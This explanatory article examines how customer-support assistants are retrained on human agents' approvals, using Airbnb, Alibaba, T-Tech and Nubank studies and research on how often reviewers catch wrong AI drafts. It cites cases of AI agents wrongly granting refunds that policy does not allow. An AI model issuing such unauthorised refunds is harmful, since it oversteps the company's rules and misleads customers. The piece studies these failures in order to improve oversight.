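# Training customer-support assistants on human-approved replies: how agent annotations feed model updates and what they guarantee

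## How AI-drafted support replies work and what approval means

Many companies now use an AI assistant to draft replies to customers' chats and emails. A human support agent reads each draft and sends it, changes it, or throws it away.

The company can also store that choice, along with anything else the support agent notes about the draft, and train the next version of the assistant on it. Any such stored judgement is an annotation. This is attractive because the company needs examples of good and bad replies, and its staff already judge replies all day.

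An approval is a support agent's decision to use a draft. It doesn't establish that the draft was correct, though people can easily read it that way. A company that trains on approvals is assuming that agents seldom approve wrong drafts or reject correct ones.

### A refund ticket, from message to decision

In an invented example, a guest books a flat from a rental company on November 3 for $600, for a stay that begins on December 12. On December 3 she cancels and sends a support request, or ticket, saying that her plans have changed and asking for her money back. The company refunds the full price up to 14 days before check-in, half between 14 and seven days, and nothing after that. Check-in is nine days away, so the company owes her $300.

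The rule is a real one, the "Limited" policy that Airbnb introduced on October 1, 2025, as ShortTermRentalz reported. A notice from Airbnb also describes a full refund for cancelling within 24 hours of booking, a deadline this guest missed by a month. The rest is made up, including the company, which until October 1 gave full refunds up to seven days before check-in. Its old rule still appears in many past cases and in a help article that nobody took down.

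The draft comes from a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece from patterns in its training text. That text contains nothing about this booking and perhaps little about the company's rules, so before drafting, the system searches a knowledge base of policies, help articles and past cases. Engineers call this combination of search and drafting retrieval-augmented generation. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Airbnb piloted with support agents in the United States, and its steps are typical.

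The first step is retrieval, which finds passages in the knowledge base related to the customer's message. A model turns each passage into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It does the same with the message, and the system picks the passages whose lists are closest to the message's. Zhao and colleagues settled on 75 candidates because fetching more turned up few additional relevant ones. For the refund ticket, the system retrieves both the current policy and the stale help article. They cover the same subject in nearly the same words, and similarity of subject doesn't show which one is in force.

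A second model ranks the candidate passages by reading the message alongside each one and estimating how likely the passage is to be relevant. The top eight go to the writing model. The limit is eight because the writing model can take in only so much text, and replies became less helpful with more passages. This step doesn't guarantee that the current policy will rank above an old article.

Then comes generation. The language model receives the message, the details of the booking and the chosen passages, and writes. Airbnb's interface showed the support agent two drafts at once, sometimes from different models. Suppose the refund ticket produces these:

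- The $600 draft is warm. It says how sorry the company is that the trip fell through and promises a full refund, following the old help article.
- The $300 draft is curt. It states the current rule and the amount.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in early 2024, in which support agents could send an AI-drafted suggestion with one click, copy and revise it, or ignore it. They used suggestions in about 22 percent of chats, and in roughly four out of five of those they sent the text unchanged. Sending with one click is quick, but it does not record how carefully the agent read the draft.

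Anything the support agent does can become training material. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples so that its output comes to resemble them. The simplest kind uses single replies worth imitating. Another kind uses preference pairs, which are two replies to the same message with one marked as better. If the support agent marks the $600 draft as better than the $300 draft, training makes replies like the $600 draft somewhat more likely and replies like the $300 draft somewhat less likely. The mark does not record whether the agent preferred the draft for its warmth or its amount.

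### Drafting for a person, or answering alone

An assistant of this kind never replies to the customer directly, but some other support systems do. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes systems at Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users, that answer customers directly about late cards, debts and credit limits. They hand the conversation to a human when a request falls outside their written routines, they cannot fetch the data they need, or their confidence is low. At Airbnb, AI now resolves roughly two-fifths of support issues without a human, according to PYMNTS's *Airbnb Tests AI Search After Automating 45% of Support* (2026) and Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026), which give slightly different figures.

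In selective automation, an assistant takes some steps without review and leaves others for a person to approve. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes such an assistant at the company T-Tech. It began by suggesting steps to human support agents, and later took a step without review whenever its estimated chance of being right passed a threshold.

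A drafting assistant's training feedback comes from a support agent whose job includes knowing the rules. An assistant that answers alone is trained on the customer's reaction and whatever sample of conversations the company checks afterwards. The guest on the refund ticket can say whether she liked the answer, but she is poorly placed to judge whether the refund was the right size, and she has a $300 interest in the outcome.

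### Why annotation moved into live work

Before its pilot, Airbnb collected these judgements in a labelling project separate from live support work. According to Zhao and colleagues, the team prepared old and simulated conversations, gathered judgements of the replies in spreadsheets and judgements of the documents in a labelling tool, and had people review the results. Updating the models this way took three months, and annotating during live work cut that to weeks.

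Rules can change during a three-month labelling project. If the invented rental company had started one in September, by December its model would have learned from sound annotations to promise this guest $600.

Having agents label replies while they handle a ticket has an advantage besides speed, because someone labelling an old transcript often cannot see what the original agent knew. *LLM-Friendly Knowledge Representation for Customer Support* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) notes that Airbnb's support agents often don't record the knowledge they relied on or the data they checked, mostly to save time and money. An agent handling a live ticket still has the booking on the screen and can point to the document that settled the matter, or report that the search never found it. Airbnb's older labelling tools could not capture missing documents properly.

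In theory, live annotation also takes little extra effort. At T-Tech, a support agent either accepts a proposed step or does the correct one instead, and both actions produce a label. But the agent is now labelling while a customer waits, and Zhao and colleagues warn that prolonged annotation could add to the workload and wear people out.

The whole loop runs like this:

1. A customer writes, and the assistant searches the knowledge base and drafts a reply.
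2. A support agent sends, edits or rejects the draft and records annotations.
3. Reviewers, human or automated, check the annotations and drop the doubtful ones.
4. Engineers retrain the models that search, rank and write.
5. They test the new version and put it to work, and it drafts the next replies.

One pass through these steps is a round. Not every company retrains its model. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (Bako, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Airbnb tool built to guide human specialists through a case. Its maintainers edit the tool's instructions and documents and leave the underlying model unchanged.

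### Preferred, sent, satisfying, correct

"The human liked it" can refer to any of four facts about a draft: the support agent preferred it to another draft, the agent sent it, the customer was satisfied, or the reply was correct, meaning that it matched the facts of the case and the policy in force for the booking. For the refund ticket, some of these could be true and others false, in several combinations.

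| Draft | What happens | Preferred | Sent | Guest satisfied | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | The support agent likes the tone, misses the amount and sends it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| $600 | The support agent marks it as better written, then notices the amount and sends the other draft | Yes | No | Not tested | No |
| $300 | The support agent picks it and sends it, and the guest leaves one star | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
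| $300 | The support agent finds it cold and writes a new reply with the same amount | No | No | Not tested | Yes |

A preference only compares two drafts, so the preferred one can still be wrong. If the search had found only the old help article, both drafts would have promised $600, and one would still have been rated better. Agents also sometimes prefer one draft and then select the other. Zhao and colleagues list this as a common annotation error, and sometimes it surely is a slip. On the refund ticket, though, it would make sense, since one draft has the better wording and the other has the right number.

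Sending a draft is closer to an endorsement, because the support agent must stand behind the text. Companies often track the adoption rate, which is the share of drafts that support agents decide to use. Edits make this rate harder to interpret. Ni and colleagues count a suggestion as used whether or not the support agent revised it, which is reasonable for their purpose. But this means a draft that gave the crucial amount as $600 counts as a success for the assistant even if the support agent had to correct it to $300 before sending.

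Rejections are no more reliable than approvals as a sign of a reply's quality. Borovkov and colleagues sorted 9,370 rejected proposals from four days of work at T-Tech and attributed 37.2 percent of them to support agents' personal preferences or to optional steps. A model trained to treat every rejection as an error would learn a good deal about agents' preferences.

Customer satisfaction is a separate measure. In the Alibaba experiment, access to the assistant raised average ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, a small but statistically significant gain. It had no detectable effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues sensibly explain that the assistant helped agents diagnose problems and communicate faster but didn't give them any new power to fix those problems. Customers rated only about 15 percent of chats. A customer may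 also not come back because she received more than the rules allow, as the guest would with her $600.

There is also evidence that quality and customer satisfaction can rise together. Gupta and colleagues compared successive versions of Nubank's card-delivery assistant and found that customers were more satisfied with the versions that had fewer failures, as scored by AI judges (language models that grade replies). This is to be expected for a question like "where is my card?", because the customer and the company both want accurate tracking. A late cancellation is a harder case because the customer wants something the policy doesn't allow.

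Two airline test cases show that a customer's consent says little about whether the AI's reply is correct. In *MemComposer*, a 2026 paper on memory for AI agents, a customer whose plans have changed expects a full refund. The AI wrongly declares the booking eligible, the customer says yes, and the AI refunds $104. In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), a model treats a booking more than 24 hours old as still inside the 24-hour refund window, and the customer approves the cancellation believing that a full refund is available. The AI acted without a support agent in both cases, but an agent would have heard the same "yes" from the customer.

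Finally, a reply that was correct when approved can become wrong when the policy changes. Su and colleagues found that nearly all of Airbnb's support procedures specify an action based on what the customer wants and the circumstances of the case. In the refund ticket, the customer wants a refund, and the booking's policy and the nine days left before check-in mean that half should be paid. A booking made and cancelled in September, also nine days before check-in, called for a full refund. The support agents who approved full refunds then were correct, but their approvals are still in the training data.

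Checking a reply against policy, the obvious remedy, works only where the policy is written down. Bako and colleagues tested their tool on 132 real cases. In 22 of them, the passages it quoted were not enough to reconstruct the approved guidance, typically because the articles it had retrieved left out a step that experienced specialists knew. The answer key was guidance that specialists had earlier approved with a thumbs-up, and the researchers did not audit it again. They argue that errors in the key can only have lowered the tool's score, which is true where the tool was right and the key was wrong. But if the specialist and the tool had both relied on the same out-of-date article, their answers would have agreed and the test would have counted the case as a pass.

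## What support agents record and how the records are checked

The click that sends a draft doesn't show why the support agent chose it or which rule the agent relied on. In Airbnb's pilot, Zhao and colleagues collected much more information by asking 40 support agents to annotate drafts while answering customers in the United States. The agents covered more than 5,000 cases. They had time to fill in a form because they worked on a messaging channel where Airbnb has to reply within hours.

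Each agent annotated about 11 cases a day on top of normal work. At that pace, 40 agents would annotate 5,000 cases in about 12 working days. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the study was short and doesn't show how annotation habits would change over a longer period. They don't say how they chose the cases.

### Four judgements on one ticket

The form has four steps. Here is how an agent would complete them for the refund ticket, where one draft promises $600 under the old rule and the other correctly offers $300.

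The support agent starts by comparing the two drafts and marking one as slightly better, better or significantly better. This grade lets engineers set weak preferences aside later. The screen shows the drafts in random order because, if one model's draft always came first, a habit of favouring the first draft would look like a preference for that model.

Next the agent records whether to use a draft and explains why in free text. The agent can write, for example, that the wording is good but the amount is wrong, which the preference grade can't show.

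In the third step, the agent rates the documents that the writing model received. For training, Airbnb used the labels "relevant", "helpful" and their opposites. None of these means "out of date", so an agent on the refund ticket could reasonably mark the stale help article as relevant.

Finally, the agent reports missing knowledge, meaning anything needed for the reply that the search didn't supply. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a guest who complains of being charged for a booking that the host hasn't accepted yet. The agent's screen lists the booking's status, a help article, an internal instruction and a similar past case. The agent selects the items that helped and fills in the status, "pending". If the search for the refund ticket had found only the old article, an agent who knew the new policy would add it at this step. This may be the most valuable of the four steps for updating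 the assistant, because it can bring in documents that the system failed to find.

The median time was 1.30 minutes for the preference, 0.95 for the adoption decision, 1.87 for the documents and 1.63 for missing knowledge. These add up to roughly six minutes a case, or about an hour a day at the pilot's pace. The mean times are much higher, between 3.4 and 4.6 minutes a step, and add up to nearly 16 minutes a case, or almost three hours a day.

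Zhao and colleagues prefer the median because a minority of very long entries pulls up the average. The median describes a typical entry fairly, and some of the long ones may come from agents who left the form open while they did something else. But the total time a company spends on annotation depends on the average, so it matters whether agents were working on the form throughout those long entries. The annotating agents were about as productive as colleagues who didn't annotate, which would be hard to achieve while spending three hours a day on forms, so the actual time is probably nearer the lower figure.

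### Accept or correct

T-Tech's agents record much less. They accept or correct the steps its assistant proposes, without filling in a form or giving a reason. These steps include clicking a button, sending a message, transferring the chat and closing it.

Borovkov and colleagues explain that the assistant needs approval only for critical actions, the ones that affect the customer, and can open screens and do other harmless things by itself. After a rejection, the agent takes over until the next critical action, when the assistant resumes. The records therefore contain accept-or-reject labels only for critical actions. If the assistant skips a screen it should have checked, no label records the omission unless an agent later rejects the resulting message.

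Over one week, agents accepted 91.7 percent of proposed transfers, 86.73 percent of proposed clicks and 84.81 percent of proposals to close the chat, but only 50.81 percent of proposed messages to customers. Borovkov and colleagues attribute the lower rate for messages to wording, tone and policy constraints. Agents also have more room to prefer their own version of a message, because there are more acceptable ways to write one than to transfer a chat. A transfer also relieves the agent of a difficult case, so agents may accept one even when it is wrong.

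Agents' preferences explain only some of the rejections at T-Tech. To estimate the other causes, the team used simple rules to sort the 9,370 rejected proposals into seven groups by what the assistant had proposed and what the agent did instead. Annotators then read 100 examples from each group and noted why the agent had rejected each one, and the team scaled the results up to the full set.

| Reason for the rejection | Estimated share | Example |
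|---|---|---|
| The assistant was wrong | 43.2% | It proposed closing the chat with work still to do |
| The proposal was acceptable | 37.2% | The agent softened the wording or added an emoji |
| The system had a blind spot | 6.9% | The customer had sent the key facts as an image |
| Other | 12.7% | Rare cases with no common pattern |

With samples of this size, chance alone could move the 37.2 percent by about four points either way.

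Some of the genuine errors may come from the model's input rather than the model itself. Borovkov and colleagues suspect that up to about 26 percent of rejections result from how the system assembled and trimmed the case before passing it to the model, sometimes cutting out a crucial message. Retraining the model on cases with a missing message would penalize it for ignoring information it never received.

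The researchers recommend replacing the yes-or-no signal with graded labels, such as "acceptable with minor edits", "incorrect" and "missing verification". Airbnb's free-text reasons can provide the same information, but they take about a minute a case. Neither company has published a comparable analysis of approvals. Borovkov and colleagues didn't sort accepted proposals in this way, so the share that were mistakes is unknown. That figure would have been more useful for judging how reliable an approval is.

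### Checking an annotation against the reply

Airbnb did check its annotations. Human experts and an AI judge compared what an agent had recorded with what the agent then wrote to the customer, and looked for four kinds of inconsistency:

- The agent prefers one draft and then uses the other.
- The agent rejects a draft for its formatting and then uses the same formatting in the final reply.
- The agent gives advice based on a policy but labels the policy document irrelevant.
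- The agent mentions an essential detail, such as a refund amount, but doesn't record it as missing knowledge.

All four checks compare an agent's choices only with the same agent's other choices. Suppose one support agent overlooks the wrong amount on the refund ticket. This agent prefers the $600 draft, sends it, marks the old help article as relevant and reports nothing missing. These choices are consistent, so the record passes. If a second agent catches the mistake and sends the $300 draft, but prefers the wording of the $600 draft, the reviewers would flag a preference mismatch.

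The AI judge can't do much better. In the example instructions that Zhao and colleagues publish for checking missing knowledge, the judge receives the conversation, the agent's reply and the documents the agent listed, but not the policies currently in force. It then decides whether those documents are enough to resolve the customer's issue. Given a $600 reply and a help article that promises full refunds, a judge would likely answer that they are.

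Zhao and colleagues use "agreement" to mean that an annotation matches what the agent went on to do. The agreement score does not measure whether the reply was right. It averages the human experts' and the AI judge's scores, and a higher score means fewer conflicts. The reviewers did not see the agents' labels, which should have kept them from deferring to the agents.

| Step | Old offline project | Live pilot | Timing study, annotated at once | Timing study, annotated later |
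|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 63.5% | 83.2% | 67.5% | 66.9% |
| Adoption | 72.1% | 77.5% | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| Relevance of documents | 43.6% | 92.3% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| Missing knowledge | Not measured | Not reported | 76.5% | 63.9% |

Moving annotation into live work increased agreement most for document ratings, where it more than doubled. Some of this increase is surely a real improvement, because an agent on a live ticket has the booking on the screen. But some may come from how agreement is measured. In the pilot, the person who rated the documents also wrote the reply that reviewers compared the ratings with. In the offline project, people annotated old and simulated conversations, so the reply was often written by somebody else. People's ratings tend to match their own replies better than other people's, whether or not the ratings are correct.

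### When to ask for the annotation

Customers in a live chat won't wait six minutes while an agent fills in a form, so Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment comparing cases annotated during the conversation with cases annotated after it ended. The experiment covered about 2,000 cases, and agents used the same tool for all of them.

The delay made almost no difference for three of the steps, but agreement on missing knowledge fell from 76.5 percent when agents annotated at once to 63.9 percent when they annotated later. The drafts and documents are still there to judge after the chat, but an agent who found the answer elsewhere has to remember where. Zhao and colleagues recommend asking about missing knowledge straight away where the channel allows a short delay, and leaving the rest until the customer has an answer.

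That seems like good advice, though the size of the effect is less certain than the averages suggest. The human experts' scores fell by 6.5 points, from 76.8 to 70.3 percent, while the AI judge's fell by 18.5 points, from 76.1 to 57.6 percent. The drop in the human scores is statistically significant by itself but only about half the drop in the combined figure.

Zhao and colleagues justify combining the scores with a correlation above 0.90 between the judge and the humans. The eight pairs of averages they publish from this experiment have a correlation of about 0.90, so the figure probably describes those averages. If so, the judge and the humans agree about which steps go badly, but they may still flag different annotations.

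Agreement on the preference scores was 83.2 percent in the main pilot results but about 67 percent in the timing study, whether agents annotated at once or later. Even the human experts alone gave no more than 72.8 percent. A general change in reviewing standards seems unlikely to explain the gap, because the scores for adoption and documents differ by less than three points between the two sets of results. Different agents, different tickets or a change in how reviewers scored preferences might account for it. Zhao and colleagues offer no explanation.

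The gap affects how much credit the method deserves. Live annotation raised agreement on preferences by almost 20 points over the offline project according to the main results, but by about four according to the timing study. A company considering live annotation would want to know which figure to expect, because these preferences become the pairs that train the writing model.

### Dropping the doubtful examples

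Before retraining, Airbnb uses rules to drop annotations with low review scores or weak preferences. An AI judge also removes examples that don't follow the instructions given to the model, or that look inconsistent with what the agent told the customer. The judge removed 14.3 percent of the training examples for the search and ranking models, and 34.5 percent of those for the writing model.

Zhao and colleagues tested the filter by training models on the same batches of annotations with and without it. With the filter, the share of relevant documents that the search placed among its top 75 candidates rose from 0.670 to 0.708. The overlap between the documents that the assistant cited and those that humans cited rose from 0.112 to 0.131, where 1 would mean identical lists.

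Support agents reviewed the replies for factual accuracy and compliance with policy. Correctness was 0.880 both with the filter and without it, so removing a third of the writing model's examples made no difference to this score. This is roughly what one would expect, because the filter looks for broken instructions and inconsistent agents. It wouldn't remove a confident, consistent approval of a $600 refund, even if the refund broke policy.

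Even the two improvements should be read with caution. Three of the five figures for unfiltered training (0.670, 0.394 and 0.112) are identical to those Zhao and colleagues report elsewhere for models trained on the old offline annotations. Three matches to the third decimal place could be a coincidence, but a surprising one. If the numbers came from the offline models, the comparison mixes the effect of the filter with the effect of annotating during live work, so nobody can tell how much the filter contributed.

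An appendix to the paper also reports that the search model did best when its training data included annotations that reviewers had disputed, while the ranking model did best without them. This does not strictly contradict the comparison, since the AI filter and the reviewers may object to different examples, but it makes the case for cleaning the search model's data weaker than it looks from the comparison alone.

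### The tickets nobody annotates

Checks and filters only cover the annotations that agents record. For larger deployments, Zhao and colleagues propose replacing the long form with short optional questions that agents skip by default. This would save time but introduce selection bias, because the annotated tickets would differ systematically from the rest.

Evidence from other settings suggests that few people would answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports on a chat tool for programmers with optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Over nine weeks, users rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 replies, or 0.6 percent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses ratings of the chatbot Claude, warns that people who click such buttons are self-selected and may do so mostly when a reply is notably good or bad.

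A missing approval is also easy to misread. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an approval is recorded only when the user likes the reply and does something to show it. Chatbot users often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation, so a company that counts every uncopied reply as a failure will underrate its chatbot's casual replies.

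The standard correction is inverse-propensity weighting, which Zhao and colleagues list as future work. It weights each annotation by one divided by the ticket's propensity, meaning its chance of being annotated. If agents annotate one in ten tickets in a group, each annotation from that group counts for ten tickets.

Suppose a rental company's assistant drafts 1,000 replies in a week, of which 800 answer simple questions about check-in and 200 concern refunds. Agents find the check-in drafts dull and annotate 10 percent of them, but they annotate half of the refund drafts.

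| Type of draft | Drafts | Good drafts | Annotated | Annotated as good | Weight | Weighted good drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check-in | 800 | 720 | 80 | 72 | 10 | 720 |
| Refund | 200 | 120 | 100 | 60 | 2 | 120 |

In the raw annotations, 132 of 180 drafts were good, or 73 percent. After weighting, the total is 840 out of 1,000, and the true figure is 84 percent. The raw figure was too low only because refund drafts, which are harder to get right, made up more than half of the annotations but only a fifth of the work.

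The example works because, within each type, good and bad drafts were equally likely to be annotated. Suppose instead that agents annotate refund drafts mostly when something is wrong, covering 30 of the 120 good ones and 70 of the 80 bad ones. They have still annotated half of the refund drafts, so the weight is still 2. But the company estimates that 60 of the 200 refund drafts were good, when 120 were. Knowing how often agents annotate refund drafts doesn't correct the estimate, because the chance of an annotation depends on whether the draft is good, which is what the company wants to measure.

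Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested how accurately chatbot quality can be estimated when only some answers are rated. They took about 10,000 chatbot answers that already had quality scores, hid the scores, and simulated users who rated some of the answers. When the chance of a rating depended only on the topic, weighting the ratings by topic gave an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of the true share of good answers. When dissatisfied users were up to three times as likely to respond, the weighted estimate was off by almost 12 points, and when they were up to 30 times as likely, it was off by 31. The raw average was still worse, with an error of 43 points in the most extreme case.

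Their own method relies on an assumption about how much more often unhappy users respond. It kept the error between 4 and 13 points, but it did worse than simple weighting when unhappy users were no more likely to respond. For support agents, the direction of the bias is unclear. An agent might skip the form because the draft was obviously fine, in which case the skipped drafts would be better than average, or because the ticket was hard and the queue was long, in which case they would probably be worse.

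Weighting also did little for training when silence counted as rejection. Wang and colleagues simulated sparse approvals on three public datasets and trained models to predict which replies people really liked. A standard form of propensity weighting did slightly better than no correction on two datasets and worse on the third. Their own method did better on all three. It separately estimates how likely users are to like a reply and how likely they are to show that they like it.

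Weighting cannot correct a wrong annotation. If 10 of the 60 refund drafts that agents marked as good in the table promised the wrong amount, each would count twice, and the company would add 20 bad drafts to its total of good ones. Weighting also cannot make up for tickets that had no chance of being annotated. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which support agents mark the help entry that would have solved the problem, but only in conversations that the AI failed to resolve and passed to a human. This is a sensible way to find gaps in the search, but it provides no human annotations of conversations that the system counted as resolved, including any where the customer left with a wrong answer.

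An employer, unlike the maker of a public chatbot, can choose tickets at random and require agents to annotate each one. The company then knows every ticket's chance of selection, and an agent's mood or workload has much less influence on which drafts get a label. People seem to comply when feedback is part of the job. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports that a small trial of an AI tool for genetic analysis collected 96 feedback forms for 111 conversations, after the researchers had asked participants to submit one for each completed analysis. The rate ranged from 67 percent for one participant to 100 percent for others, so a company would still need to check who was skipping the form, and on which tickets.

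## How often reviewers catch a wrong draft

A wrong reply enters the training data as approved only when the assistant drafts it and a support agent lets it through. The catch rate is the share of wrong drafts that agents correct or reject. If 100 drafts promise the wrong refund and agents correct or reject 60 of them, the catch rate is 60 percent.

Agents may miss errors because they are tired, don't know the rule, or trust the assistant too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this last problem, automation bias, as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

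### From missed errors to wrong approvals

A company that trains on approvals needs to know what share of the approved drafts are wrong. That depends on three rates:

- e is the share of all drafts that are wrong.
- c is the catch rate.
- f is the share of correct drafts that agents needlessly reject.

Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 drafts and 10 percent are wrong. Agents catch 60 of the 100 wrong drafts and approve the other 40. They also reject 20 percent of the 900 correct drafts, perhaps because they dislike the tone, and approve 720. So 40 of the 760 approved drafts are wrong, or 5.3 percent. The general formula is:

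e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The top line is the wrong drafts that slip through, and the bottom line adds the correct drafts that agents approve. Here is how the result changes for the same 1,000 drafts:

| Catch rate | Needless rejections | Wrong drafts approved | Correct drafts approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
| 30% | 20% | 70 | 720 | 8.9% |
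| 20% | 20% | 80 | 720 | 10.0% |
| 30% | 40% | 70 | 540 | 11.5% |

Without review, 10 percent of the drafts would be wrong, so a catch rate of 30 percent improves the approved drafts only slightly. When c equals f, review doesn't improve them, because agents discard correct and wrong drafts at the same rate. In the last row, agents discard correct drafts more often than wrong ones, so the approved drafts are worse than a random sample.

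These rates are invented but plausible. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes a newer T-Tech assistant that answers customers directly about a referral program. Expert reviewers found at least one error in 9.3 percent of its interactions, compared with 25.9 percent for the scripted bot it replaced.

Data from T-Tech's older assistant allow a rough estimate of f. Borovkov and colleagues reported that agents rejected about 49 percent of its proposed messages. Across all types of proposal, 37 percent of rejections were needless. If the same was true for messages, agents rejected about 18 acceptable messages for every 51 they accepted. That puts f at about 26 percent, or higher if some of the accepted messages were wrong.

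### Twenty physicians and four bad drafts

The closest experiment on catch rates comes from medicine. Biro and colleagues published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, and both PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describe its results. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington reviewed AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

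- One misspelled the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One blamed a stomach bug for a child's symptoms, which pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

On average, physicians caught about one-third of the bad drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician fixed all four. In a survey afterwards, 90 percent said they trusted the drafts. If reviewers caught one-third of wrong drafts, and the error and rejection rates were those in the first row of the table, 8.5 percent of approved drafts would be wrong.

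Between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians sent the bad drafts with no edits. Since at least 65 percent missed each error, at least four of the 20 must have edited the draft and left the error in. An edited reply looks as if someone read the draft carefully, but a company that trained its model on these replies as expert examples would teach it outdated vaccine advice.

The one-third figure doesn't apply directly to customer support. Two of the four errors were failures to recognize an emergency, which takes medical judgement, while a support agent can often check a refund against the booking on the screen. The physicians also knew that no real patient would receive their replies. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts they saw were bad. Biro and colleagues suggest that people pay less attention when drafts are usually right, so support agents who see one bad draft in 50 might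 do worse. Four errors are also too few to give a reliable average, even for medicine.

### Typing mistakes and broken rules

In a much larger experiment, the catch rate depended heavily on the type of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 people online to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each participant checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the answers for the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

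Participants caught 82 percent of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure, less than the 50 percent expected from random guessing. A summary of those rules appeared on every screen. Participants also rejected a correct suggestion 79 percent of the time when it looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction in emissions accounting.

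The $600 draft in the refund ticket contains a rule-based error. The amount matches what the guest paid and is wrong only under the current policy. Support agents know their company's rules better than these participants knew emissions accounting, so 31 percent is probably too pessimistic for them. But they too would probably catch a misspelled name more often than an out-of-date rule.

Participants who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference. Participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds), and about as long on the ones they misjudged. A company therefore can't count on viewing times to identify careless approvals.

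### When checking makes people surer

More time to investigate doesn't necessarily help reviewers catch a wrong draft. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw an answer from GPT-4, knew that its answers were usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online.

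When the AI's answer was wrong, participants tended to be more confident in it after their research than before. The research had some value, because their confidence rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. But they got 73 to 74 percent of questions correct, and would have scored 75 percent by accepting every answer from the AI. Ten people who did the research without seeing the AI's answers scored 73 percent.

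Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. It persisted in a second wave of participants who earned $15 for each correct answer. A support agent handling the refund ticket could make the same mistake by reading the $600 draft, searching the knowledge base, finding the old help article and taking it as confirmation.

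In a separate study of 192 people, those who read AI-written arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions the AI got wrong, but not overall. Showing an agent two drafts, as Airbnb did, might similarly help when one says $600 and the other $300, but it wouldn't help if both drafts followed the old article.

### Reviewers who reject most drafts

Some studies have found that people trust AI too little rather than too much. In a military identification task, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that both West Point cadets and members of the public were more likely to discount correct AI advice than to accept wrong advice.

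Expertise may also protect reviewers from automation bias. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), many of the studies that found this bias used online workers with no stake in the task. Three studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of it, and all four studies that found no automation bias used experts on suitable tasks. This is a good reason to expect support agents to do better than Beck's participants, although Biro's physicians were also experts doing familiar work and they missed most of the errors.

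Clinicians in live pilots did not use most drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies and found average use of no more than 20 percent across the live pilots that reported it. In one pilot, clinicians used 2.6 percent of drafts with little or no editing. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 staff at a New York health system used 19.4 percent of drafts.

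A clinician who starts from a blank page is unlikely to repeat the draft's mistake, so low use keeps many wrong drafts away from patients. But it doesn't show that the drafts clinicians use are more accurate than the ones they discard. Suppose 10 percent of all drafts are wrong, and staff discard 80 percent of drafts purely because they are too long. If length is unrelated to accuracy, 10 percent of the drafts they use will still be wrong. Length may well have influenced the New York staff's choices, since they preferred concise, information-rich drafts.

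*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Dartmouth College, estimates how much editing AI-drafted replies to patients would need. An AI judge compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written separately, and estimated what the clinician would have to add or delete. The researchers didn't observe clinicians editing drafts. They drew their tests from 2,000 conversations. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes an analysis of 146,000, but the researchers used the other 144,000 as training data.

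On a scale where 1 means no editing, average content scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.20, depending on the test and the method of adapting the models. These scores are very low, but they measure how closely a draft matches one clinician's reply, and two clinicians can give different replies that are both correct. The study therefore suggests that clinicians would edit drafts heavily, but it doesn't show how often they would notice an error.

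### The missing figure for customer support

No published study appears to have measured how often support agents catch wrong drafts. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence from live support, a 2024 experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao. In that experiment, the AI answered customers directly while support agents supervised and could take over.

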